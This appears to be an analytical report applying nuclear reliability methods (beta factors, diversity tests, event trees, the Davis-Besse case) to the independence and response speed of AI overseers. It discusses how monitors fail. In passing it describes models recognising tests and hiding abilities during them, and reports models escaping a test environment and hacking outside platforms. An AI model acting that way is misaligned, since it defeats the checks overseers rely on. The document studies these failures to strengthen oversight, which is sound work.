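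A shared toolkit can still be worth having, because more people check it. Suppose two bodies' separate toolkits each hide 3% of flaws, and each body misses another 17% for unrelated reasons. If all these misses are independent, both bodies miss 0.2² = 4.0% of flaws. With one shared toolkit that hides only 1%, they both miss about 0.01 + 0.17² = 3.9%. Here, the shared toolkit has to be nearly three times as reliable as each separate one to match them on joint misses.

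Some overseers also fund others. UK AISI is among METR's funders, and the European AI Office pays METR for advice on assessing loss-of-control risks. METR's other named supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts. METR's list gives no amounts, so it does not show whether METR could operate without any one funder. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, discloses more in *Funders*, which lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

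### The White House and the new auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord set no dates. In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by December 31, with minimum internal standards for technical controls due a month later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

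On the map, arrows run from the developer to each auditor for money and evidence, and also for standards if the auditor uses the developer's own. Because the auditor depends on the developer for these, it adds little protection against a developer that conceals something, though it may catch honest mistakes. If all six developers hired the same firm, each developer's map would still show one auditor, but an error in that firm's method could affect all six audits.

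Both the US center and the accord depend on the White House. The companies agreed the December dates with a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, at a meeting also attended by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Kratsios had by then co-managed the US center for several months. The article also relays a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and one other official. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports critics' fears that the center could mute its findings to suit the industry. Others argue that the move could bring the center more prominence and money. The center's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

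A separate executive order, EO 14409, also gives two roles to one official. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for judging models' hacking abilities and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. The federation proposes adding federally funded research centers as assessors because they do not depend on developers' money. But these centers already work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so the proposal would avoid a shared tie to developers but introduce one to the defense establishment.

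The table applies the backward search to some of these bodies.

| Pair | Documented suppliers in common | Direct tie |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and METR | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for model access; Inspect Evals | UK AISI helps fund METR and supplies Inspect |
| UK AISI and the US center | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for model access; Inspect Evals | 2024 agreement on joint tests and staff exchanges |
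| METR and Apollo Research | UK AISI for Inspect | – |
| US center and the accord's auditors | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; White House task force | – |

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the 2024 agreement in *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The agreement predates the US center's change of name and priorities, so it is unclear how much of it still operates.

### From arrows to probabilities

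For each arrow, analysts can ask whether the recipient could still report the flaw in time if the supplier failed. If it could not, the dependency is strict and belongs in the fault tree as a named event. If it might, the dependency is loose, and analysts allow for it by assuming a higher beta factor.

Suppose an evaluator and an institute each miss 20% of flaws, and one of those 20 percentage points comes from a scoring error in their shared toolkit. That error goes into the tree with a probability of 1%. The two bodies also exchange staff and share a funder, which might lead them to dismiss the same warning. If β for the remaining misses is 0.1, the two bodies miss the same 5.9% of flaws, and this rises to 8.5% if β is 0.3. No one has measured how much a staff exchange or a common funder adds to β, so analysts should report both results.

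The number of links two bodies share does not measure how correlated their failures are, so β should not rise by a fixed amount per link. For example, take two pairs of bodies in which each body misses 20% of flaws. The first pair shares five links, each of which makes both bodies miss the same 0.2% of flaws, for a total of 1%. The second pair shares one link, a faulty answer key that hides 6% of flaws from both bodies. Both bodies miss about 4.6% of flaws in the first pair and about 8.0% in the second.

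A link can even lower the joint miss rate. The UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* announced that the two countries' institutes would share research findings. This added an arrow to the map, but it might help Australia catch a flaw it would otherwise have missed. Having few links also has drawbacks. American states choose their own software for assessing defendants' risk of reoffending, so no single failure can spread nationwide, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that they do not share performance data either. Bodies with no links can still miss the same flaws because those flaws are hard to find.

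### Hidden ties

Counting links also makes an open organization like METR look more entangled than one that publishes nothing about its partners. Even METR's list may be incomplete. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organization, that apply to matters including METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies. METR does promise to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot mitigate when it assesses a company.

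Much less is public about the US government's testing. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not release it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The US center has also stopped publishing its research. Outsiders therefore cannot map who sees a test result or who can overrule it.

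A hidden strict dependency can lower the minimum number of failures needed to silence every overseer, but never raise it. A hidden source of evidence, such as a whistleblower, can only raise that number or leave it unchanged. Suppose the auditor in the eight-node map turns out to use the same toolkit as the evaluator and the institute. The number of pairs whose joint failure silences every overseer then rises from three to nine, and six of the nine do not include the developer. If the developer cooperates fully, silencing every overseer now takes two failures elsewhere instead of three.

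## Nuclear diversity and defense-in-depth tests applied to AI oversight

Analysts can assume that a component shared by several overseers has failed and check what oversight would remain, even if they cannot identify every dependency between overseers or count the problems that overseers miss together because of those dependencies. American regulators test digital reactor protection systems, which shut a reactor down in an emergency, in much the same way.

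Software fails differently from older equipment. Joint hardware failures often come from slow processes such as corrosion. Wyman and Johnson point out in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that these failures are often spread over time, so staff may find the first before the last occurs. Identical copies of a program, by contrast, can all fail on the same input at the same moment. According to the NRC's guidance for reviewers, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such failures are, but analysts can work out their consequences. Counting past failures helps little. Ma and colleagues report that common-cause failures of all kinds in American plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, and a study of digital failures is unfinished.

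### Assuming that the shared part fails

Preckshot, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, a 1994 guide for the NRC (NUREG/CR-6303), describes a test that works like this:

1. Divide the system into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose failures analysts can reasonably expect to stay inside it, such as one computer and its software.
2. Decide which blocks are alike. Two blocks count as identical unless a common failure is acceptably unlikely.
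3. Assume that all identical blocks fail together, and that each sends out the most harmful signals it credibly could.
4. Assume that everything else works correctly and responds exactly to those false signals.
5. Go through the events in the plant's accident analysis. For events likely to happen during the plant's life, the remaining equipment and operators must keep radiation below 10% of the regulatory dose limit. For rarer accidents, they must keep it below the full limit.

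Analysts then repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next set of identical blocks. They do not need to know what the software error is, and Preckshot considers it impossible to list every potential error. Engineers decide afterward whether to fix the weak points the test reveals.

Two computers in separate rooms can still disturb each other through a network, so physical separation alone does not make them separate blocks. Preckshot asks for one-way communication and checks on incoming data, and treats any blocks that can affect each other as one. By the same rule, an evaluator and an institute that agree on their findings before either reports should count as one overseer.

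### The same test for AI overseers

In this invented arrangement, five bodies could learn of the network-intrusion ability described in the fault tree. The safety team and the evaluator test the model and use AI models to grade its work. The institute counts an attack as successful only if the model retrieves a hidden file, so it needs no grader. The auditor reads the developer's procedures and test summaries, and the regulator reads the developer's risk assessment. The table shows which bodies could still detect the ability before release under each assumption.

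| Body | The developer's documents mislead | The documents and the test copy of the model mislead | All AI graders share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | No | No | No |
| Evaluator | Yes | No | No |
| Institute | Yes | No | Yes |
| Auditor | No | No | No |
| Regulator | No | No | No |

The safety team fails in the first column because its report is evidence from the developer. The auditor and the regulator may do their jobs perfectly, but they have only false documents to work from.

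The second column is the most worrying. The evaluator and the institute do not need the developer's documents, but they do need its model. If the developer gives them a weaker version than the one customers will get, no oversight body can detect the ability before release. Real overseers such as UK AISI, the US center and METR share this weakness because they depend on developers for early access. One remedy is a limited first release, which the institute could test through an ordinary customer account before the full release.

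If all the graders share a blind spot, the institute is the only layer left. The evaluator could add some protection by having its staff read a random sample of the model's answers. If one answer in 100 reveals the ability, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one that does.

A "yes" means only that the body could detect the ability. Step 4 assumes that whatever survives works perfectly, but a real institute might miss, for example, one such ability in five.

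Preckshot also considers accidents that distort the readings of the sensors meant to detect them, and his remedy is to measure something else as well. A model that hides an ability during tests would similarly mislead every body in the table, because all the direct tests measure behavior. For AI, the additional measurement could be of the model's internal activity.

Overseers should repeat the block test when their tools change, because two overseers who were independent when people graded their tests may no longer be independent once both use AI graders. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) similarly says that engineers must redo an old plant's safety evaluation if new digital parts can invalidate the license's assumptions about independence.

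### Six kinds of diversity

Analysts compare two blocks on six kinds of diversity to decide whether they are alike. Preckshot ranks the possible differences within each kind, and the middle column gives examples from the top of each ranking.

| Kind | Strong difference in a reactor | Possible counterpart in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analog and digital technology | Fixed rules and an AI judge |
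| Equipment | Fundamentally different products from different makers | Toolkits and grading models with no common supplier |
| Functional | Inserting control rods and injecting boron | Measuring a dangerous ability and checking whether safeguards block its use |
| Human | Different design companies | Separate organizations with separately trained staff |
| Signal | Pressure and neutron flux | Test answers and training records |
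| Software | Different algorithms and program structure | Tests with different tasks and scoring rules |

Using a different programming language ranks last among the software differences. The experiment with coding agents supports that ranking, since programs in different languages contained the same geometric mistake.

Diversity is no substitute for independence. If two unlike systems can interfere with each other, Preckshot tells analysts to assume that they fail together.

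### Scoring diversity

Under Preckshot's guide, reviewers had to judge how much diversity was enough. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007, 2010) was meant to settle the question with seven attributes, 25 criteria and three baseline strategies. The attributes are the six kinds of diversity, with equipment diversity split into manufacturer and processing hardware.

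- Strategy A uses fundamentally different technologies. Sizewell in England has a computerized main protection system and an analog second one.
- Strategy B uses different approaches within one technology. Olkiluoto in Finland combines ordinary processors with chips whose circuits engineers configure for the task.
- Strategy C uses different architectures within one approach, such as two makes of processor.

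Each strategy also requires other differences, including separate design companies and different signals.

The score combines two sets of weights. The first follows Preckshot's rankings. In an attribute with four criteria, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and with three they are 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167. The second set reflects how often 15 existing designs and published positions used each attribute. They used the three signal criteria 39 times out of a possible 45, so the signal attribute has a weight of 39/45 = 0.867. The full formula is

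Score = (100/271) × sum over attributes of (attribute weight × total weight of the criteria met).

The score is the weighted sum divided by 2.71, its average across the 15 cases, so a score of 1 is average. A design that meets the two strongest signal criteria gets 0.867 × 0.833 × 100/271 = 0.27 from the signal attribute.

By this formula, strategy A scores 1.40, strategy B 1.32 and strategy C 0.98. A typical Westinghouse backup system scores 1.07, although its equipment is only a different version from the same manufacturer. It scores higher than strategy C because many smaller differences add to its total.

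### Two pairs of overseers

A simpler score is enough to compare pairs of overseers. Each kind of diversity gets 0 points if the two overseers are alike in that respect, 1 if they differ partly and 2 if they differ fundamentally.

The first pair is a nonprofit evaluator and a government institute. Each writes its own tests of the model's behavior and uses a different grading model, but both run everything on the same toolkit. The second pair is two teams within one institute. One team tests the model's behavior, and the other inspects training records without AI graders.

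| Kind of diversity | Evaluator and institute | Two teams in one institute |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 0 | 2 |
| Equipment | 1 | 2 |
| Functional | 0 | 1 |
| Human | 2 | 1 |
| Signal | 0 | 2 |
| Software | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 10 |

The two separate organizations score much lower. An analyst would have to give human diversity more than seven times the weight of every other kind to reverse the order.

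The block test shows which shared failures each pair can withstand. If all AI graders share a blind spot, both members of the first pair fail, but the team reading training records in the second pair can still detect the danger. If officials press the institute to approve a model, both of its teams may give in, but the nonprofit in the first pair can still object. The first pair is therefore better protected against that pressure, despite its lower total score. A government choosing between the pairs should decide which shared failure it fears most before it looks at the totals.

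### Five levels or five copies

The International Atomic Energy Agency divides defense in depth into five levels.

| Level | In a nuclear plant | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults through sound design and operation | Train a model without dangerous abilities or tendencies |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Monitor the model in use and correct problems |
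| 3 | Control accidents that designers planned for | Block misuse or withdraw the model |
| 4 | Limit severe accidents beyond those plans | Contain a model that its developer no longer controls |
| 5 | Protect the public from a radioactive release | Help victims and repair damaged systems |

The five bodies in the block test mostly repeat one check, so they do not form five levels of defense. The safety team, the evaluator and the institute all check the results of level 1 before release, and the auditor reads documents about the same work. A regulator who can order a model's withdrawal belongs partly at level 3, but needs somebody to report the danger first.

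Monitoring after release would add a second level only if it still worked when the earlier tests had missed something. If the developer monitored users only for abilities that testers had found, the monitoring would also miss any ability the testers missed, so one mistake would defeat both levels.

Preckshot groups reactor instruments into four layers: normal control, automatic shutdown, emergency cooling and operators' displays. All four need sensors, so designers try to ensure that no shared sensor failure disables more than one layer. According to the NRC's *BTP 7-19* (2010), early policy on digital failures did not address designs that combine all four layers in one digital system. A developer who used a single AI model to grade tests, monitor users and sort incident reports would combine layers in the same way.

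A working second level can reduce misses more than another tester would. With a miss rate of 20% per tester and a β of 0.3, adding a fourth tester lowers the joint miss rate from 6.3% to 6.0%. Separate monitoring that caught half of what three testers missed would lower it to 3.1%, although some harm might occur before the monitors noticed.

### US policy since 2023

Under the NRC's 1993 policy, a plant needed a diverse backup wherever a common software failure could disable a safety function. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners to accept arguments based on risk, including for designs with no diverse automatic backup. They approved the proposal with edits on May 25, 2023.

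Under the revised rules in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023), an applicant must still consider each common-cause failure, but may show that it is not risk significant or that measures other than diversity can prevent or limit it. The applicant must provide a diverse backup if the failure is risk significant and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate. The main control room must also have independent, diverse displays and manual controls, unless the applicant proposes an alternative with a comparable level of safety. Applicants can still follow the older approach, because the NRC staff designed the risk-based one as an addition.

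The NRC is still trying to make digital upgrades easier. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (November 2026) reported a draft that removes wording some plant owners might read as barring digital changes to reactor protection systems.

AI overseers cannot yet make the same risk-based argument. A nuclear applicant can use a probabilistic assessment of the whole plant to show that a failure matters little, but an AI developer has no comparable assessment to show that a shared grader's blind spot is insignificant. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) found that five safety-critical industries all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements, and it recommends the same for AI. The block test could supply a fixed requirement now, for example that at least one body must still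 be able to detect a dangerous ability when all AI graders fail.

### Objections to the tests

The scores rest on judgment. The 2010 method assumes that designers use the most effective kinds of diversity most often, although they may use the cheapest or most familiar. It also leaves NASA and airliner designs out of the weights, partly because they rely on mature development processes instead of diversity. The published counts are not fully consistent, since three criteria have 16 recorded uses among 15 cases. According to the NRC report, nobody can yet quantify the effect of diversity. In its 2024 guidance, the NRC warns that the scoring method has not been benchmarked and should not be the sole basis for calling a design diverse enough. The scores for the two pairs of overseers have the same limits and are useful mainly for showing where the members of a pair are alike. The block test also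 requires judgment about which blocks are alike, but it does not involve adding unlike things together.

Critics can also object that layers that differ in form may still miss the same things. NUREG/CR-5485 warns that even diverse pumps can share parts and surroundings, and Preckshot notes that two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under different labels. Similarly, AI judges from different companies shared many misses, while fixed rules and a judge shared far fewer. Current US policy partly answers this objection by requiring an applicant who relies on a diverse backup to document why the same failure is unlikely to disable it. An AI overseer that claims to be independent could provide the same documentation for each shared failure in the block test.

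Diversity costs money and adds complexity. Two overseers with different methods may disagree more often, and somebody must work out which is right. An unusual overseer may also be a poor one. Preckshot warns that a company with little nuclear experience may guarantee diversity but make basic mistakes that a more experienced one would avoid.

A different kind of overseer can be worth adding even if it is somewhat less reliable. Suppose the first body misses 20% of flaws. If a similar second body also misses 20%, and β is 0.3, the two together miss 8%. A different kind of body whose misses are independent of the first's could miss 40% and produce the same joint rate. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity as protection against uncertainty, which engineers use more heavily when they know less or when a failure would be worse. By that standard, the case for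 diversity is stronger in AI oversight than in a plant whose equipment engineers have studied for decades.

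## Noticing a danger and acting on it

Diverse overseers make it more likely that somebody reports a danger, but a report prevents harm only if somebody with the power to stop the model acts on it in time.

### From flaw to action

Engineers trace such sequences with an event tree. Unlike a fault tree, it works forward from a starting event and branches at each step into success or failure. For oversight, the starting event is a dangerous flaw in a model. The table follows 1,000 hypothetical flaws.

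| Step | Flaws that reach this step | Flaws that get no further |
|---|---|---|
| At least one body notices the flaw | 1,000 | 50 |
| The body reports it in time to somebody who can stop the model | 950 | 10 |
| That person believes the report | 940 | 94 |
| That person acts in time | 846 | 188 |

Officials stop the other 658. Flaws that nobody notices or reports are misses, so their share is the joint miss rate, D, which the beta-factor and alpha-factor models estimate. Disbelief and late action are response failures. Their rate, R, is the share of reported dangers that nobody stops in time, or 282/940 = 0.30. Oversight as a whole fails with probability

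D + (1 − D)R = 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.30 = 0.34.

Detecting every flaw would lower this only to 0.30, while halving R would lower it to 0.20. Adding a fourth similar tester, which cut D from 6.3% to 6.0% in the earlier example, would stop about 2 more flaws in 1,000. Improving detection matters more when detection is the weaker part. With D at 0.50 and R at 0.05, even a perfect response would leave half the flaws in place.

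Detection may also have redundancy that response lacks. Three evaluators are redundant because one report is enough to raise the alarm, but all three may report to the same official. If that official does nothing, oversight fails no matter how many evaluators reported the danger. If two authorities could each stop the model, and each independently failed to act on 30% of reports, R would fall to 0.09. But authorities seldom decide independently, especially when one reviews the other's decision.

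### Adding a second official

Nuclear analysts face the same problem when one operator error makes another more likely. Their standard treatment comes from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann published as a handbook in 1983. Analysts assign each pair of successive tasks one of five levels of dependence, based on how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas, in which k is the probability that the second task fails if the first has no influence on it.

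Suppose an official fails to act on 30% of true reports, and a second official reviews every decision not to act. The second official, judging alone, would also be wrong on 30% of true reports, so k = 0.30.

| Dependence | Probability that the second fails if the first did | With k = 0.30 | R with both officials | Overall failure if D = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
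| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

If a reviewer works in the same office as the first official and reads only that official's memo, the dependence between their judgments is probably high or complete, and the review would add little or nothing. Dependence might be low if the reviewer works for another agency and studies the original test results before learning what the first official decided.

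Each formula is a weighted average of k and 1. As dependence increases, the weight on 1 goes from 0% to 5%, 14.3%, 50% and finally 100%. If both people have the same failure rate, this weight equals the correlation between their failures. The nine AI judges that amounted to two votes had a correlation of about 0.44, so they would fall just below high dependence, where the weight is 50%.

As with the beta factor, the same level of dependence matters more where failures are rare. Low dependence makes an operator who errs once in 1,000 times about fifty times as likely to fail, but it raises the official's probability of failure only from 30% to 33.5%.

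Little evidence supports the weights. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for the values and recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated the weight from an experiment in which students raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. In eight example pairs of actions, the weight ranged from 20% to 100%, although each estimate is based on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. Dependence was weaker when the two actions used different parts of the control display and stronger when they required different kinds of thinking, perhaps because a diagnosis and the action that follows it are a single task. The same student performed both actions, so the results are weak evidence about one official reviewing another.

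IDHEAS, a newer NRC method, is used to assess how one human failure changes the conditions for the next. It fits the second official's situation. By the time the review begins, the release is closer, the file contains an argument for doing nothing, and the reviewer has to contradict a colleague.

### The Davis-Besse reactor head

In 2001 the NRC had a serious warning about the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio but let the plant keep running past the agency's own target date for an inspection. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reconstructs the decision.

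Another plant had found cracks in the tubes, or nozzles, that pass through the lid of its reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would escape. In August 2001 the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant refueled at the end of March.

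The six other reactors from the same manufacturer all had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. In September NRC staff concluded that the plant met only one of five safety principles. They drafted a shutdown order, which went to the commissioners in November. The agency then asked FirstEnergy whether it could offer anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day the company proposed to run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, assign a specific operator to stand ready to start emergency cooling, and shut down by February 16. One NRC official regarded the measures as "window dressing", but the agency accepted them within days.

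After the shutdown, workers found cracked nozzles and a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid. Leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel to a lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was bulging slightly and showed signs of cracking.

Inspectors missed the cavity even though they had seen acid deposits on the lid and in clogged air monitors. They did not recognize what the deposits meant or fully pass the information on. But the agency knew about the danger of the nozzle cracks and took it seriously enough to draft an order.

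According to GAO, the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown, but it could not get that proof without shutting the plant down. The agency's inspector general also criticized this standard of proof, and concluded in December 2002 that the NRC had allowed the delay largely because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the claim about cost.

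The commissioners rejected most of the inspector general's findings. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003), the agency's chairman, replied that the expert staff had unanimously found that a short delay posed no significant safety concern. The August request had always allowed owners to argue for a later date, and the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. Meserve considered it hindsight to criticize the decision because of corrosion that nobody knew about. The commissioners did accept that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and understood FirstEnergy's measures better. The company had never planned to give the operator only that one task.

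The defense is fair about the cracks, but the staff's unanimity is less reassuring because none of them knew about the corrosion. The agency estimated that the cracks added 5.4 in 100,000 per year to the probability of core damage, more than five times the level at which its guidance generally rules out a change to a plant. GAO's consultants judged even that figure too low, mainly because it ignored corrosion. Missing the corrosion therefore also weakened the agency's response to the cracks, which it did know about. The formula treats D and R as separate, but an agency that overlooks one problem may also underestimate another.

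An NRC task force made 51 recommendations after the incident, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. But the NRC disagreed when GAO recommended specific guidance on when to shut down a plant.

### Who could stop a frontier model in December 2026

A developer can always hold back its own model. Among outside authorities in the EU and the United States, the European Commission has the clearest power to intervene. Under the AI Act, it may request that a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as the European Commission's *Article 93* sets out. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for the most advanced models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes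 talks with developers as the first choice, with formal powers available if talks fall short. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office may open a structured dialogue before requesting access to a model, and again before requesting measures. These talks can clear up misunderstandings, but they take time.

The powers were soon tested. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on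 August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. If the Act does not cover them, officials could believe a report about such a model and still lack the authority to act.

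American state laws mainly give officials information. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The office cannot order a developer to withdraw a model. Earlier California proposals would have required a "kill switch" and outside audits, but the final law dropped both, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

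Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models, but none had become law by December 4, 2026, according to the news site Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This would reverse the burden of proof that delayed the NRC, because a release would have to wait until doubts were resolved instead of going ahead despite them.

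Reporting deadlines vary widely. The EU's are in its voluntary Code of Practice, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) and BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarize. California's are in SB 53, which is available on Counsel Stack.

| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
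| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Other serious incidents, depending on severity | Up to 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Suppose a developer discovers an incident, and the flaw that caused it will cause much worse harm 20 days later. A report on day 15 leaves officials five days to act, while a report on day 3 leaves them 17. If they need ten days to check the evidence and issue an order, only the earlier report is soon enough, and even that is too late if they first spend a month in dialogue.

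These deadlines also mostly apply after something has gone wrong. The National Law Review's summary of SB 53 lists the triggers as unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and, with no injury required, a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. An evaluator's finding before release that a model could break into company networks would not by itself fit any of these. The EU Code does require developers to send the AI Office a report on serious risks before they put a model on the market, but the developer writes it.

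Who receives reports can affect D and R in opposite directions. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting systems in nine American industries. Regulators can act on what they learn, but companies may hesitate to report to an agency that can fine them, and regulators may avoid asking for reports that would make the regulators themselves look bad. Agencies without such powers tend to be trusted more. For example, NASA runs the aviation regulator's voluntary reporting system because NASA does not regulate airlines. A similar system for AI might bring in more warnings, but an urgent warning would help only if it quickly reached somebody who could stop the model. Wei and Heim suggest that learning from incidents and holding companies accountable may require separate systems.

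### False alarms

Adding overseers also adds false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a dangerous flaw, and each body misses 20% of those flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the safe models. One body produces 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so 30% of its alarms are true. With three bodies, a β of 0.3 for misses and independent false alarms, officials receive true alarms for 47 models and false alarms for 257, so only 15% of the flagged models are dangerous.

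Officials who have investigated many false alarms may be slower to believe the next report. With one body and R at 30%, the overall failure rate is 44%. Three bodies lower that rate only if R stays below about 40%. A fourth body catches so little more that raising R from 30% to 30.2% would cancel its benefit.

Even accurate reports can overwhelm the people who read them. GAO found that nuclear plants typically prepare several hundred problem reports a month, and that NRC inspectors have time to follow up on only some of them. People can also dismiss a real warning because they have a familiar explanation for it. At Davis-Besse, the NRC was convinced that the acid on the reactor's lid came from leaking joints above it.

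Officials could wait until two of the three bodies agree. In the example, that cuts false alarms from 257 to 27, and 62% of the remaining alarms are true. But it also raises D from 6.3% to 11.3%, because only one body notices some flaws. The rule is worthwhile if it increases officials' trust in reports enough to offset the rise in D. With R at 0.40, acting on any single report gives an overall failure rate of 44%. If waiting for two reports lowers R to 0.30, the rate falls to 38%. Agreement is weaker evidence if the bodies share a faulty grader, since they may then all raise the same false alarm.

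A short automatic delay would avoid the choice between ignoring a lone report and trusting it completely. One report could postpone a release for ten days while another body repeated the test. Each false alarm would delay a release by up to ten days, but a warning could have an effect before officials believed it.

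## When the overseen party adapts

Developers and officials know how others check them and can change what they do in response, which a pump cannot do. AI systems may be able to adapt too, since frontier models can recognize many tests and adjust their answers. A check's miss rate, measured before anything depended on the result, may therefore not hold once the result determines whether a model goes on sale.

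### Selection, concealment and search

The beta-factor model uses one miss rate Q, one shared fraction β and, implicitly, one fixed population of flaws. An overseen party that adapts can change any of the three.

In selection, the developer chooses a lenient evaluator, so the typical Q no longer applies to the bodies doing the checking. Suppose half of all evaluators are strict and miss 10% of flaws, half are lenient and miss 40%, and all err independently. The average miss rate is 25%. Two evaluators drawn at random both miss 0.25² = 6.3% of flaws, but two lenient ones chosen by the developer both miss 0.4² = 16%. An analyst who knew only the average and the 16% would calculate a β of 0.6, although the evaluators share no cause of failure. The analyst would then expect a third evaluator to lower the joint miss rate only to 15%, when even another lenient one would lower it to 6.4%.

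A developer that conceals flaws shapes the evidence that overseers see. If a shared log left out test results at random, β could account for the omissions as it does for any other common cause. But a developer has most reason to hide the flaws that would delay a release, so β is no longer constant. Suppose two bodies each miss 20% of minor flaws and β is 0.3, so that 8% of minor flaws get past both. If the developer hides all evidence of a quarter of the serious flaws, both bodies miss 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 31% of those. For serious flaws, each body's miss rate is therefore 40%, twice the rate for minor flaws, and β is 0.74. Records of minor flaws would not reveal this difference.

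In search, somebody looks for flaws that every check misses. This breaks the assumption that flaws arise independently of the overseers' weak spots. In the earlier example of flaws that differ in difficulty, one flaw in ten was undetectable by any oversight body. Anyone who knew which flaws those were could get one past every body each time. Search need not be dishonest. A developer who keeps revising a model until it passes removes the flaws that the checks find and keeps the ones they miss.

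### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

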